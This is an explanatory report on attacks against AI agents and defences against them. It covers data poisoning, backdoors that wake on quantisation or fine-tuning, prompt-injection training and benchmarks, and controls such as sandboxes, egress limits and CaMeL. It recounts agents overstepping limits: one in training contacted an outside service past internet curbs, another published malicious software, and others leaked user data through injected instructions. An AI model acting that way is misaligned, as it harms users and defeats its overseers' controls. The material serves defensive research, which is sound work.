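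Screening missed many of the poisoned records. The best of four guardrail models flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web records without flagging any clean ones, but it would have left more than 370 in the data. In a separate experiment, where Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned records to the data directly, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. For the tool records, the best detector would have left 158 of 200 poisoned records, and 100 had been enough for a 97.1% attack success rate. The researchers did not retrain a student model on the screened records, so these comparisons only suggest how well the attack would survive screening.

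Later training didn't remove backdoors that agents had already learned. Boisvert and colleagues took a tool-using agent with a planted backdoor and trained it with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. The agent's success rate on those tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and an agent can finish a task while also leaking data. In another test, they retrained a backdoored web agent on a clean version of its original data, and the backdoor still worked every time.

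### Backdoors that wake when the deployer changes the model

Deployers often compress open-weight models so they fit on cheaper hardware, usually by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Rounding discards information, and an attacker can exploit this loss to hide a backdoor.

Suppose the compressed format only has steps of 0.1. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two models that behave differently at full precision can be identical after compression. The attacker first makes a model with malicious weights θₘ, then looks for weights θₚ that behave normally but round to the same values, so that *Q*(θₚ) = *Q*(θₘ), where *Q* is the rounding function. The attacker publishes θₚ, which behaves normally when tested at full precision but becomes the malicious model when a user compresses it.

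*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) was the first study of this attack on agents. An existing version, designed for models that write text, produced agents too clumsy to be useful to an attacker, making about five tool calls where one was needed. Liu and Yan changed only part of the network, which kept most of the agent's ability to use tools.

The experiments covered six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, three common compressed formats and three planted behaviours: calling the attacker's chosen tool, inserting a marker into an otherwise correct call, and recommending a particular travel company. At full precision, none of the models showed the planted behaviour on any triggered input. After compression, the success rate was between 76% and 100%, and above 90% for 12 of the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. These figures are for the format in which the attack worked best in each case,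 so a deployer who picked another format could face a lower rate.

The trigger can arrive at runtime in content that the agent fetches. When Liu and Yan put the trigger in a tool result, the compressed 9-billion-parameter agent carried out the attack in all 30 trials, and the full-precision version did so in none. In a simulated banking task, the compressed agent also copied account details from a memo into an outgoing payment. The attack requires a doctored model, a deployer who compresses it, and text that triggers the attack, and each part looks harmless alone.

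The attack doesn't work with every kind of compression. Its success rate was 87% with AWQ, a widely used method that treats weights separately, but fell to zero with GPTQ, another widely used method, which rounds each weight in a way that depends on its neighbours. The attacker also has to guess the name of a tool that the victim's agent will have. Liu and Yan did not test models larger than 9 billion parameters.

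Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) tests defences against an attack called FAB, in which the harmful behaviour stays hidden until somebody fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning on the customer's own clean data completes the attack, so checking that data for poison would find nothing.

A safety check applies only to the version of the model it was run on. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. They also found that harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety training, so a deployer has reason to test again after any change, even without suspecting an attack.

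### Harm before release

Developers now train and evaluate agents with real tools, so an agent can cause harm outside the laboratory before anyone deploys it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent in training made unauthorised contact with an outside service in September 2026, and that the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During an evaluation at Anthropic, a Mythos 5 agent published the malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

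Neither case involved an outside attacker, but both show that a developer needs runtime controls during training as well. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The training run should have stopped automatically, but staff had to stop it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

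Attackers can also exploit the training of such an agent on outside content. If the agent obeys a prompt injection and still earns its reward for finishing the task, the next update can make it more likely to obey again. A developer can penalise the behaviour, but a penalty may not prevent it. OpenAI said its reward signal had already correctly penalised what its agent did, and decided not to resume training that model.

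## How far can training protect an agent at runtime?

Developers can train a model to resist hostile text in general, even though they can't foresee which emails a customer's agent will open. Every deployer who uses the model then benefits without installing anything. The two main methods are teaching the model to rank instructions by their source and training it on large numbers of prompt injections, often ones found by an automated attacker.

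Both methods produce a probabilistic control, because they only change how likely the model is to obey the wrong text. The protection depends on how often the model fails and on what happens when an attacker keeps trying.

### Ranking instructions by source

The harness labels each item in the context with a role, and training can teach the model to prioritize instructions by role. The developer builds conversations in which a lower-ranked item contradicts a higher-ranked one, such as a tool result that tells the agent to abandon the user's request. Training rewards the model for acting as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. When there is no conflict, the model should still use the lower-ranked text as information.

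OpenAI trained such a ranking, called an instruction hierarchy, into GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested that model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, messaging, travel and banking tasks while some of its tool results contain injections. Five kinds of pre-written attack succeeded 47.29% of the time on average. When the attacker could revise the injected text after each failure, the stronger of two search methods succeeded on 37 of 40 selected tasks.

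A model can therefore learn a ranking and still obey strangers about half the time. We don't know how much the ranking helped, because He and colleagues did not test a copy of the model trained without it. Other models may have learned their rankings better.

A ranking of instructions can only settle conflicts between them, so it can't stop attacks that create no such conflict. For example, an email can give a false account number for an invoice without containing any instruction that conflicts with the user's request to pay.

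### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer puts injections into the tool results of simulated tasks and adjusts the weights until the agent ignores them. The supervised version records what the agent does on a clean copy of the task, then trains it to take the same steps when the injection is present. In the reinforcement learning version, the agent attempts the attacked task itself. He and colleagues score each attempt as

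*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*),

where *U* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Both are 0 otherwise, so the agent earns its reward only by doing the user's job and leaving the attacker's undone. Anthropic trains Claude in a similar way: it embeds injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply.

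The *U* in the formula matters because an agent could avoid every injection by refusing to work. Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, but in an indirect injection the user has made a legitimate request.

Adversarial training can still make agents less useful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed 40.21% of AgentDojo's clean tasks before this training. It completed 15.46% after supervised training on one collection of attacks, and 29.90% after reinforcement learning on the same collection. One possible reason is that an agent scores zero both when it obeys the attacker and when it ignores the injection but gives up too early, so the score alone doesn't identify which mistake to correct.

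People can't write enough injections by hand to cover thousands of tasks, so developers train a second model to do it. This attacker model proposes an injection, the target agent runs the task, and the attacker earns a reward if the agent obeys. RL-Hammer and PISmith are two published examples. Researchers built them to test agents, but a developer can also save the successful injections and train the defence on them.

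### When more attacks give a weaker defence

An attacker who breaks the agent more often seems likely to supply better training material. To test this, He and colleagues ran both methods on 560 pairs from the AgentDyn benchmark, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal.

PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and collected 7,132 injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates were closer, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer, though PISmith again collected more injections.

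The team then trained each model on each collection and attacked the resulting models in three ways not used in training. One attack used fixed text that imitates chat formatting. The other two searched for a working injection over about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks. Its last column is for the team's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
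|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but the test had only 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. PISmith was behind by eight tasks in the first row, but only by one in the third and two in the fourth, and it was ahead by one in the second. The experiment is good evidence that attacks that succeed more often don't guarantee better training data, but weak evidence that PISmith's data are generally worse.

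He and colleagues suspect that the attacker models kept reusing the same tricks. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by using it on other tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, which the attacker can change while keeping the same trick. An agent trained on thousands of these rephrased examples may then learn to resist only that trick.

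To check how narrow the attack strategies were, He and colleagues had one language model describe the strategy behind each successful injection. Another rated, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds. Nobody has validated these ratings against human judgement, and the team doesn't claim that narrow strategies are the only cause of the weaker defences.

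PIPETTE-Red gives its attacker an additional reward of *A* × (1 − *E*), where *E* rates how fully the known strategies explain the new injection. Repeating a known strategy earns almost none of this reward, and nonsense earns none because it doesn't fool the agent. PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the list of known strategies every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon loses this extra reward.

On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red's score on the unseen attacks reached about 0.60, and its injections gave the strongest defence in all four setups. It also produced the largest collection of injections on both models (8,299 and 2,112). Size and variety increased together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

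### What PIPETTE-trained agents withstand

The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent to make two checks in its written reasoning before it acts. The agent first looks for any instruction in the latest tool result, then confirms that every planned tool call serves the user's request. It may use information from a tool result to fulfil that request, but may not take a new goal from it.

The training also scores individual tokens. Because the developer placed the injection and knows where it is, the training software can compare two versions of the prompt, one with an added direction to ignore the injection and one with an added direction to obey it. If the agent's next token has probability P⁺ under the direction to ignore and P⁻ under the direction to obey, its score is log(P⁺/P⁻). A positive score means the token is more likely when the agent is told to ignore the injection, so training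 favours it. This scoring isn't possible at runtime, because neither the agent nor its operator knows which text is hostile.

Most of the added security came from the simplest part of the training, reinforcement learning on PIPETTE-Red's attacks with only the whole-task score. On Qwen3-4B, this cut the success rate of the fixed chat-imitating attack from 46.19% to 3.57%. Adding the two checks and the token scores lowered it further to 1.43%, but improved usefulness more, raising the share of attacked tasks in which the agent completed the user's request from 45.48% to 58.10%.

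Across all five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, training reduced the average share of injections that the Qwen3-4B agent followed from 33.29% to 0.48%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the share fell from 47.29% to 2.24%. These are large gains, but earlier training methods also do well against fixed attacks. One of them, SecOPD, reduced the average rate on Qwen3.6-27B to 0.52%, almost the same as PIPETTE's 0.48%.

The differences between the methods are clearer against persistent attackers. In the tests below, a model wrote an injection, saw what the agent did and tried again, up to about 250 times per task. The tree search develops several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. The genetic search, which mutates and recombines its best attempts, comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past twelve published defences with adaptive attacks.

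| Model | Training against injection | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction ranking only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
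| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction ranking and PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

These rates are shares of the same 40 tasks, which He and colleagues chose because fixed attacks had already worked on them against an untrained Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore higher than they would be on randomly selected tasks. In PIPETTE's worst result, 10.0%, the attacker succeeded on four tasks.

In other respects the test was easy for the defence to pass, because the attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model and its prompts contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about the two checks could try to make the hostile action look like part of the user's request. More training might also help the attacker. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that RL-Hammer and PISmith both did better against nearly every defence of GPT-4o-mini, an old OpenAI model, when they trained for their full published schedules.

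PIPETTE also ran only one round. An agent that has learned to resist the first collection may have new weaknesses that a second attacker would have to look for.

### Claude from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

Commercial models have improved a great deal since the October 2025 study, at least on their developers' own tests. Anthropic reports how often attacks succeed against Claude in different settings, with and without added safeguards. The safeguards include probes, which check tool results for injections before the model acts on them. The browser tests in the 2026 rows also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

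The table combines Anthropic's late-2025 browser results for Opus 4.5 with figures from its July 2026 system card for Opus 5. The rates are shares of attempts, and the 2026 figures are for models using extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

| Model | Setting | Tries per scenario | Did the attacker adapt? | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, 2025 test | 100 | Yes | 8.0% | 1.4% |
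| Opus 4.8 | Browser, 2026 test | 10 | To an earlier model | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 2026 test | 10 | To an earlier model | 3.70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | To earlier models | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | To earlier models | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Opus 4.8 | Desktop control | 200 | Yes | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Opus 5 | Desktop control | 200 | Yes | 0.54% | 0.25% |

The two browser tests aren't comparable because the later one used different environments and attacks by professional red-teamers, who are paid to break the system. Their results therefore don't show that Opus 4.8 is four times easier to fool than Opus 4.5. Comparisons within a single test are safer. In one such comparison, with no safeguards on either model, Opus 5 was 8 to 13 times harder to fool than Opus 4.8. The improvement must therefore be in the model, although the figures don't separate the effect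 of injection training from that of other changes between versions.

General capability is unlikely to explain how well a model resists injections. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, yet without safeguards, 29.7% of the browser attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. In coding, only 0.45% succeeded against Mythos 5. A model can evidently resist injections well in one setting and badly in another, so deployers should look for results from the setting where their agent will work.

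The "adapted to earlier models" rows should be read with some caution. In the coding test, Gray Swan, a company that specialises in breaking AI systems, trained its attacker against older Claude models and then used it on Opus 5. According to Anthropic's September card, the browser attacks came from testing Opus 4.7. The results show that Opus 5 resists most of what worked on its predecessors, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who practises on Opus 5 itself.

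### Comparing Claude with GPT-5.6

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of injections from public competitions, built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. It covers coding, tool use and desktop control. The attacks are fixed. Competitors wrote them against various models, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several. Each figure is the chance that an attacker finds a successful injection within the given number of tries.

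| Model | July test, 1 try | July test, 15 tries | September test, 1 try | September test, 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, did about as well as GPT-5.5, against which 20.8% of attackers succeeded within 15 tries. The corresponding rates for the two other GPT-5.6 versions were 30.4% and 43.9%. A single try against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 tries against Opus 5. The comparison comes from Anthropic's card, but Gray Swan ran it in a way that did not obviously favour Claude. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the others ran through their public services, which may have had some.

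The September test had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, up from 28 and 1,130. Opus 5's attack success rate over 15 tries was 4.8%, more than double its July result. Gray Swan had added newer attacks and changed how it ran the models, so the rate rose even though the weights had not become weaker. Success rates therefore depend on the test as well as the model.

### When an older model answers

As part of the September change, Anthropic left its cybersecurity and biology classifiers on. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead of the newer one. This setup is closer to what customers experience, but the result no longer measures only the model named in the table.

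On Gray Swan's benchmark, switching from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 made little difference. Opus 4.8 handled 23% of the runs and failed in 0.06% of them, compared with 0.07% of the runs Fable 5.1 handled itself.

The coding test against Gray Swan's trained attacker looked very different:

| Model | Card | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
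| Mythos 5 | July | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% |
| Fable 5 | September | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Opus 5 | July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% |
| Opus 5 | September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, yet the rate was more than twenty times higher in September. Answers from Opus 4.8 probably explain some of the difference, since about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the other benchmark went to that model. They don't easily explain all of it, because Opus 4.8 obeyed 7.03% of these attacks in July. Even if it had answered every request, the rate would not have reached 9.26% unless the attacks or the settings had also changed.

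Gray Swan found that the runs labelled "without thinking" in its earlier tests of Claude 5 models had used thinking. This error doesn't affect the figures here, which are all for runs with thinking.

Training protects a deployed agent only when the trained model is the one that answers. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still falls back to Opus 4.8 in some cases, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

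### What repeated attempts add up to

If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This formula predicts more success than attackers had in these tests. In Gray Swan's July test, Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single tries. Over 15 tries, the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but the reported figure was 2.0%.

Rounding can't explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is much wider for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its single-try rate of 3.1% would give 37.6% over 15 tries, but the reported figure was 20.0%.

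The formula overestimates because success rates vary between scenarios, as they did between prompts in Hu and colleagues' backdoor tests. Let *pᵢ* be the success rate in scenario *i*. The overall chance of at least one success in *k* tries is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over all the scenarios. For more than one try, this is lower than the formula's result for the average rate, unless every scenario has the same *pᵢ*. Extra tries add nothing in scenarios where the attack never works, and little where it works often, because the attacker has usually succeeded already.

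Opus 5's desktop test is an extreme example. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) worked, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios instead of one.

In that scenario, 7.5% of attempts succeeded, which gives an attacker about a 69% chance of success within 15 tries. In each of the other 13 scenarios, no attempt succeeded in 200 tries. The average of 0.54% is therefore a poor description of all 14. A company whose agent resembles the vulnerable scenario is at serious risk, while others may be fairly safe. A company can't learn from the average which group it belongs to, so it has to test its own agent with its own tools and typical inputs.

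The share of scenarios in which an attacker eventually succeeds is often more useful than the share of attempts that succeed. In the July coding test, Opus 5 obeyed only 0.56% of attempts, but a persistent attacker eventually succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. The share of scenarios matters more to someone who wants one particular company's contract.

### Is prompt injection nearly solved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the optimistic case. Its main evidence is that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Real attackers also have a harder job than Anthropic's testers did, because they usually don't know exactly how the target is set up and each failed attempt may alert somebody.

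Opus 5 scored zero only with the outside safeguards on. Without them, attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios. Mythos 5 also scored zero with the safeguards on, but attackers broke 71 scenarios without them. Training clearly made Opus 5 better than Opus 4.8, but the safeguards contributed more to its perfect score.

An agent that passes every scenario in a test can also still fail in scenarios that weren't tested. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything browser agents do, up to 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, and attackers can look for situations that no tester included.

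The developers have been more cautious. When prompt injection attacks on Opus 4.5's browser agent succeeded 1.4% of the time with safeguards, Anthropic wrote that even 1% was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Opus 5 has since lowered the success rates, but this is not a guarantee like the one parameterised queries gave databases against SQL injection.

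If "solved" means that ordinary attacks almost always fail, prompt injection is arguably nearly solved for a well-tested browser product with its safeguards on. That level of protection may be enough for an agent that compares hotel prices, but an agent that can make payments or send out contracts needs other defenses as well.

The number of possible targets makes this worse. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 companies whose assistants all use one model, and injections succeed against that model 0.1% of the time on average. The attacker can expect one theft on average, but because the assistants share the same weights, an email that works on one is more likely to work on the rest. The same 0.1% average could mean that every such campaign robs one company, or that one campaign in 1,000 robs every company and the others fail.

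## Which controls around the model limit the damage?

A deterministic control can still prevent harm when a hostile email manipulates the model. Suppose the code behind the sales assistant's send tool accepts only addresses in the company's customer register. If the email causes the model to call the tool with any other address, the code won't send the contract. Rewording the email won't help the attacker, because the check doesn't use the email's text.

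*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes the principle as separating the actions a model proposes from the host program's authority to carry them out. The paper claims no formal guarantee for its system. A rule in code protects an agent only under two conditions.

First, the rule has to cover every route to the harm. Google's coding agent Antigravity refuses by default to open certain private files, but Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* recounts an attack in which the model got around this by using a shell command instead of the file viewer.

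Second, the code behind a control has to be sound. Cursor's list of approved commands failed because of a bug (CVE-2026-22708). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar mistake in Claude Code, which used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could put a command in those settings that would run before the question appeared.

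### Least privilege

The simplest control is to limit the assistant's access to what its job requires. It needs to read price lists and customer contracts, but it doesn't need the payroll folder or permission to change or delete files. Removing that access limits what an attacker can do after taking over the assistant.

Passwords and access tokens need the same treatment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly, work only for the current task and stay out of the model's context. Anthropic points out that a credential can't be stolen from the agent's working environment if it never enters it, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model's overreach.

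Keeping an agent's permissions narrow takes work because the access it needs can change during a task. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in granting each permission when a task requires it and revoking it afterwards, but says this approach is poorly suited to recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

### Sandboxes

In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and it has no network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, they also apply to any script or program the agent starts, so the agent can't get around them by writing a script.

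In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had little basis for treating it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft.

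Claude Cowork, a product for people who may not be programmers, uses a stronger barrier. It runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user has chosen. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them.

Sandboxes also have drawbacks. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. A sandbox doesn't protect the files that the user puts inside it, so their protection depends on the folder's own settings.

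### Limits on outgoing traffic

Many deployers let an agent contact only an approved list of sites, because stolen data, such as a contract, is useless to an attacker until it leaves the company. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026, similarly limits outgoing requests. Willison welcomed it because fixed mechanisms enforce the limit, rather than an AI model that an attacker could persuade to ignore it. OpenAI's security chief said the mode wasn't meant for everyone, since it removes some useful functions.

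Attackers can still steal data through an approved site. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's own service, so that address was on its approved list. Outside researchers placed a malicious file and an access key for their own Anthropic account in a user's folder. The agent followed the file's instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the researchers' account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because it went to an approved address.

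Anthropic now recommends treating each approved domain as permission to use every function available there. It fixed this case with a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic and rejects any key except the one issued for the session.

A second case involved Claude's web tool, which was supposed to visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. That restriction stops a model from writing private data into a web address. But the tool also followed links on pages it had fetched. In July 2026, a researcher built a site with a separate link for each letter, and the agent spelled out its user's name by choosing which links to open. Willison reports that the attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by blocking the tool from following such links, which also took away a normal way of browsing.

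### Plugin vetting and fixed versions

A company can allow only plugins that someone has reviewed and pin each one to the reviewed version. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to an earlier version would not have received the line of code that copied every email, and pinning would also have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases. However, security fixes must also wait for approval.

Pinning a plugin's version doesn't help if the plugin runs on its supplier's server, because the supplier can change it there. For example, a connector that could only read data last month may be able to write data today. OpenAI recommends treating any new action or destination as a security change and keeping it switched off until its owner has reviewed it.

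Vetting code doesn't make the content it retrieves safe, either. A GitHub connector may pass every malware check and then load a document containing a stranger's malicious instructions into the model's context. As Anthropic notes, checks on versions and signatures address malicious code but not prompt injection.

### Human confirmation

Asking a person to approve each risky action covers cases that no rule anticipated, and it means an attacker has to deceive a human as well as a model. It works badly when the prompts come too often. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

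More direct evidence comes from a coding study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces these prompts. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by approval fatigue.

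People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject some plans for being poor rather than dangerous. Still, the sales company would do better to ask for approval of a few important actions than of every call. It could require approval only when the assistant sends a file to a new address, and have ordinary code display the file and address, since a hostile email could influence a description written by the model.

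Sandboxes and user confirmation can complement each other. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask before taking actions whose effects stayed inside the sandbox.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An attacker can steal data through an injection only if the agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) doesn't consider a filter that catches 95% of attacks an adequate substitute, because an attacker can keep trying until they find one that gets through.

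Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can use sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

The third property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it includes changing data. The rule therefore covers an agent that deletes customer records after reading a hostile email, even if it steals nothing. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

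The sales assistant fails both tests. The company could remove any of the three properties, but each choice costs it part of the service.

| What the company removes | How | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from approved senders | Answer new customers |
| Private data | It searches only a folder of public documents | Discuss or attach a customer's contract |
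| Unsupervised sending | It writes drafts, and a person sends them | Reply on its own at night |

Letting the assistant reply only to the sender would not be enough, because the sender may be the attacker. Approved senders are not completely safe either, since an attacker may have broken into a customer's mailbox.

The company could instead run two assistants, one that answers strangers with access only to public documents, and another that handles contracts for the staff and reads no outside mail. The two must not share a memory. Meta counts properties within a session that begins with a fresh context, but the MemoryDojo experiments showed that the harness can carry a hostile note from one session into the next. Memory that outside mail has influenced should therefore count as untrustworthy input.

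### CaMeL, step by step

The Rule of Two treats the whole agent as contaminated once it has read a hostile email. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) instead tracks individual pieces of data, so an agent can have all three properties and still be safe against many injections. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send a customer, Keller, the price list for the product mentioned in Keller's email this morning. An attacker wrote that email and wants the contract of another customer, Brandt.

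1. The planning model sees the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the product name, finds the matching document, looks up Keller's address in the customer register and sends the document there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable and never shows the text to the planning model.
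3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the email and returns the product name. It has no tools. The email can make it return a false name, but can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter attaches two labels to every value. The sources record where the value came from, and the readers are the people who may see it.
5. When the program combines values, the interpreter combines their labels. The result has all the sources of its parts, but only those readers who may see every part.
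6. Before the send tool runs, a policy written in code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

For two values *a* and *b*, with sources *S* and readers *R*, the fifth step is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = *S*(*a*) ∪ *S*(*b*) and *R*(*a*, *b*) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*).

The policy lets the assistant send message *m* to recipient *r* only if *r* is in *R*(*m*) and every source of the address is trusted.

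When there is no attack, staff and all customers may read the price list. The product name came from Keller's email, which only staff and Keller may read. Only staff and Keller may therefore read both, and the address came from the company's own register, so the interpreter sends the document.

The attacker can try three things. First, a passage telling the agent to send a second email has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the program contains no such step. Second, a passage can make the quarantined model return the name of Brandt's contract, and the program might then fetch that file. But only staff and Brandt may read the contract, and only staff and Keller may read the email, so only staff may read the combined value, and the interpreter blocks sending it to Keller. Third, a new address in the email has no effect, because the program takes the address from the register.

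Labels like these would be hard to maintain without the separate models. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that conventional tracking follows data as a program copies it, whereas a model may summarise or paraphrase hostile text, or be influenced by it when choosing a tool. CaMeL treats whatever the quarantined model returns as derived from everything that model was given, so it doesn't need to identify which words affected an answer.

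### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL also blocks some legitimate requests. If Keller writes from a new office and the manager asks the assistant to reply to the address in the email, the policy blocks the reply because the address came from an untrusted source, even though it is correct. Somebody also has to define who may read each document and which sources to trust.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how CaMeL's policies affect task completion on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times with each of two models. With the policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each model, about half as many as with them off. It blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

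Separating the planner from the data stops many attacks even with the policies off. The benchmark pairs each banking task with nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that the program written for the user's task would not contain. In the other 47, the program already makes a call that the attacker could use, so protection depends on checking the data.

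The separation failed in two runs of one task, which asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In both runs, the planning model wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named, which gave the attacker the control that the separation was meant to remove. Both attacks succeeded with no policies in force.

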